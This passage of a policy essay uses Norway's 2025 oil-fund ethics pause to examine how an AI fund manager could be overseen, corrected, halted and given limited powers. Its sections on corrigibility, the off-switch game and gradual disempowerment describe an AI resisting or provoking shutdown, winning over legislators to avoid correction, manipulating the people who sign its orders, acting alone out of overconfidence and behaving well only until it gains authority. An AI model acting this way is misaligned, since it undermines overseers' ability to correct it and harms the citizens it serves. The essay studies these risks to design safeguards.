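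Stoltenberg defended the pause as a way to protect the fund's purpose. The Council planned to look at technology companies that work for the Israeli government, and he feared that the fund might have to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) notes that the seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15 percent of the fund's shareholdings. Stoltenberg told Bloomberg that the Caterpillar decision could have become a "template" for selling technology shares. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) valued those potential sales at up to $230 billion.

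Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, replied that those shares had never been at risk. She said the decision "had no root in reality", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). Nobody can settle this now, because parliament acted before the Council gave its advice, and Norges Bank could have rejected that advice.

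Other critics focused more on who had applied the pressure. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left party, accused the government of accommodating Donald Trump and technology oligarchs. The Greens' leader, Arild Hermstad, thought the decision meant a big enough company could do whatever it wanted. According to a report for LO, Norway's main trade union confederation, a UN working group found that removing exclusion was incompatible with the UN's principles on business and human rights.

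The commission's report divided people along similar lines. Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* called the proposals the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in two decades. The commentator Martin Sandbu told NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, that weakening the Council would invite domestic and foreign interests to put more pressure on the authorities. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), from Norway's News in English, reports that Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party welcomed the changes and said the fund shouldn't be an instrument of foreign policy. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point.

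Public opinion may favour the critics. A speech by Norsk Folkehjelp, an aid organisation that opposes the changes, cites a poll in which 73 percent of Norwegians would accept slightly lower returns to help avoid human rights abuses. That support might not have extended to selling 15 percent of the fund's shares, which might have lowered returns more than slightly. Norges Bank governor Ida Wolden Bache acknowledged the dilemma in Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, saying that some choices that strengthen confidence in the fund at home may weaken its position abroad.

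One side therefore sees the vote as democratic correction, while the other sees it as political interference. A law that allowed only general instructions, not ones about particular companies, wouldn't have distinguished correction from interference. Norway's pause was general in form, but Stoltenberg openly explained it by naming three companies.

### Would an AI manager accept correction?

Norges Bank followed the new rules because its officials obey the law. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong ask how to build an AI that would do the same. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. A corrigible AI doesn't obstruct a shutdown or manipulate the people who might order one. It keeps the off switch working, or at least reports a fault, and makes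 sure people can also correct any systems it builds.

These properties are hard to produce with rewards. If an AI manager scores 100 for continuing to run and zero for being shut down, it has a reason to block the shutdown switch. If developers award 150 for a shutdown, it has a reason to provoke one. If they make the two scores equal, the AI is indifferent to being shut down and has no reason to spend money repairing a broken switch. Soares and his co-authors didn't find a complete solution. In some deliberately artificial experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

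The manager of a national capital fund could also avoid correction without tampering with its shutdown mechanism. It might build factories in the districts of legislators on its oversight committee. It wouldn't have to plan this, because training could reinforce the habit if overseers intervened less after such investments.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a more hopeful result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They showed that an AI that wants what people want, but isn't sure what that is, can have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an AI manager is considering a merger that has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 10.

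- If it acts alone, the merger is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4.
- If it defers to an overseer who always recognises a bad merger, the good ones go ahead and the bad ones don't. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7.
- If the overseer is wrong at a rate of *e*, some good mergers stop and some bad ones go ahead. Deferring is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 7 − 10*e*.

Deferring is worth 6 if the overseer is wrong 10 percent of the time. At 30 percent it is worth 4, the same as acting alone. Above 30 percent, an AI that only maximises value has no reason to defer. This limit falls as the AI improves. If 95 percent of its mergers were good, it would have a reason to defer only to an overseer who was wrong less than 5 percent of the time, which few boards could promise.

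The model assumes that the AI is trying to benefit citizens and knows both its own success rate and the overseer's. It treats the overseer's mistakes as random and equally common for good and bad mergers. It also assumes that asking the overseer doesn't lower the payoff and that a blocked merger is worth zero. If the delay from asking lowered the payoff by 1, the limit in the example would fall from 30 to 20 percent.

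An overconfident AI manager may act alone when it should defer to its overseer. Suppose a good merger gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. The manager believes that 95 percent of its mergers are good, when the true figure is 70 percent, and the overseer is wrong 10 percent of the time. By the manager's estimate, acting alone is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts alone. In fact, acting alone is worth 4 and deferring 6. Ryan Carey similarly showed in 2018 that an AI can lose its reason to accept a shutdown if its assumptions about people's values are wrong. The manager's own calculation is a poor safeguard because the manager most needs correcting when its objective is faulty.

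One reply is to take the choice away from the AI manager by having separate software hold every large order until a person signs it. This works for orders and votes that pass through a single checkpoint. It doesn't stop the AI from influencing the person who signs, so developers would still need to train it not to manipulate people.

### Stopping is not reversing

Norway's parliament stopped new exclusions in a day, but companies the fund had already excluded, including Caterpillar, stayed excluded. Stopping the manager of a national capital fund would leave far more to resolve.

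| Decision | After a halt | What reversal would take |
|---|---|---|
| A half-built factory | Contractors still charge, and workers leave | Finishing it anyway or selling the site at a loss |
| A merger | Two companies are stuck halfway | Separating their staff, contracts and computers again |
| New directors | They stay in office | Another shareholders' meeting and willing replacements |
| A refusal to finance a firm | Nothing changes | Finding a founder who hasn't given up |
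| A large purchase of shares | The fund keeps the shares | Finding buyers |

Buyers would be especially scarce. If the fund owned 95 percent of the market and wanted to sell a tenth of its holdings, other investors would have to nearly triple their share, from 5 to 14.5 percent.

Halts cost money even when nobody reverses anything. If the fund had 1,000 projects under construction and each cost $200,000 a day while idle, a month's halt would cost $6 billion. A law could reduce the damage by specifying in advance what continues. For example, payments on existing contracts might go ahead while new projects wait. People would still have to run the fund during the halt, and they may have lost the skill to do it.

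When overseers should step in also depends on how much is lost by reversing a bad decision. In the merger example, suppose instead that people could undo a bad decision for a total loss of 2, and that the results made every mistake obvious. Acting first would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2, or 6.4, slightly more than the 6 from asking an overseer who is wrong 10 percent of the time. If nobody could undo the decision, acting first would be worth only 4. Prior approval is therefore most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, even if the sums are small.

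### Losing control gradually

An off switch is useful only if citizens can still get someone to press it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system rebels. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, people put less pressure on either by refusing to cooperate.

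In their account, competition makes the problem worse. A company that replaces slow human decisions with AI gains on its rivals, which then have to do the same. The winners can use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which may reduce people's role further. The result may be impossible to reverse, even though each step can look reasonable.

A national capital fund could add to this danger, because a government funded by its profits would need its citizens' taxes less. Such a government would also find the AI manager harder to overrule. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) estimates that transfers from the oil fund will pay for about 27 percent of the government's 2026 budget. Stoltenberg has already argued that selling the technology shares would threaten the welfare state, and Tollersrud asks whether Norway can still afford high ethical standards.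 If a fund paid for 80 percent of the budget, replacing a profitable AI manager might mean cutting pensions.

One good objection is that pensioners have a lot of political power because they vote, although most of them no longer work. Another is that Norway remains a healthy democracy despite its oil money. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that voting rights last only while the people who control the police and the army respect them.

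Another objection is that citizens could use their own AI systems to notice what was happening and resist it. This would help, but the economy as a whole could still fail to serve people even if every AI faithfully served its user, just as honest employees can work for a harmful industry. A single public owner might also slow the race between companies by ordering all of them to keep people in charge, though it couldn't order foreign rivals to do the same.

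The argument is hard to test because it doesn't specify how much influence people must lose before the loss becomes permanent, so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. A legislature could respond by capping the share of its budget that comes from the fund, so that it could afford a bad year after dismissing the manager.

### Who should hold which power

No single body could safely hold every power over an AI manager. The table shows one way to divide those powers and how each holder might abuse its share.

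| Power | Possible holder | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the manager's rules after a delay | Legislature, by simple majority | Writing a "general" rule to help or hurt one company |
| Halting the manager at once | Any two of the board's chair, the auditor general and the central bank governor | Timing a halt so that the fund misses a vote |
| Renewing a mandate that would otherwise expire | Legislature, by simple majority | Threatening to let it lapse to win something unrelated |
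| Directing a particular investment | Legislature, by a two-thirds majority | Trading votes for factories |
| Vetoing selected decisions | Citizens chosen at random | Steering the panel through the choice of cases or information |
| Widening the manager's authority as its record improves | Independent regulator | Setting tests that are too easy |

Delayed overrides protect promises better than sudden ones. If changes took 90 days to come into force, a government that wanted to cut the battery founder's price before an election would have to defend the plan in public for three months. Norway's change took three days. The AI manager could use the delay to finish whatever the new rule will forbid, so the law should bar it from making irreversible decisions in that area during the 90 days.

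An emergency halt has to work immediately, so the people who can order one should be able to stop the manager but not tell it what to do. Even stopping it isn't neutral, because the fund can't vote its shares during a halt, which leaves other shareholders to choose the directors. Companies that the fund controls should therefore have to postpone shareholder meetings until the halt ends. The halt could expire after two weeks unless the legislature extends it.

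**Expiring mandates** make it safer for legislators to do nothing. If the AI manager's authority ended every four years unless they renewed it, nobody would have to win a vote to remove it. But if no people or backup system could take over, legislators would have little choice but to renew it. Expiry dates are just as important for political overrides. Norway's temporary rules have no fixed end date and apply until a new framework is ready. They had lasted more than 11 months when the commission reported. With a one-year limit, the old rules would have returned unless parliament voted again.

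The effect of a **supermajority** rule depends on whether it counts votes cast or all members. Norway's pause won 83 percent of the votes cast, so it would have passed under a two-thirds rule based on votes. A rule based on all 169 members would have required 113 votes, 28 more than the pause received, although the government might then have brought more supporters to the chamber. A high threshold makes sense for giving an AI manager more power or directing its investments. Requiring one to stop the manager would be dangerous, because a third of legislators could keep a harmful manager running.

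**Citizen panels** would involve people who aren't seeking election. Tjøtta's *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* (2026) proposes letting juries decide which companies Norway's fund excludes. Norges Bank would name a company, and a new jury of 12 randomly chosen Norwegians would vote in secret. Excluding the company would require ten votes, and the jury would give no reasons. Tjøtta draws on Adam Smith's view that people can often tell right from wrong without being able to explain it, and on the mathematician Blaise Pascal's complaint that clever moral reasoning can justify almost anything. That complaint applies well to language models, which can argue persuasively for either side.

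If 70 percent of the population favoured an exclusion and jurors voted independently, a jury would reach the required ten votes out of 12 only about 25 percent of the time. With 90 percent support, it would do so about 89 percent of the time. A jury would therefore block most controversial exclusions, which may be right for a drastic step. But a jury that gave no reasons would be unfair to directors who lost their jobs. The body that names the companies would also control what the jury can decide, so an AI manager shouldn't have that role.

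Panels can also advise on broader aims. A Norwegian citizens' panel recommended setting aside a percentage of the oil fund for sustainable investments in developing countries, even at higher risk and lower returns, according to a Reuters story on bbc.bm. Citizens can make that kind of choice without knowing much about individual companies. The panel could only advise legislators, however.

**Authority based on a record** would let the AI manager earn more freedom in one job at a time and lose it after serious mistakes. The record has to be long. If a manager makes *n* decisions without a serious error, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent would therefore take about 300 such decisions. An AI manager can place 300 trades in minutes, but 300 board replacements would take five years if it may replace only five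 company boards a month.

An AI manager that seeks more authority might also behave well only until that authority is granted, so the regulator would have to keep testing it afterwards. Because new versions are released so often, the regulator would have to choose between keeping an outdated model and giving each new version authority based on an earlier version's record.
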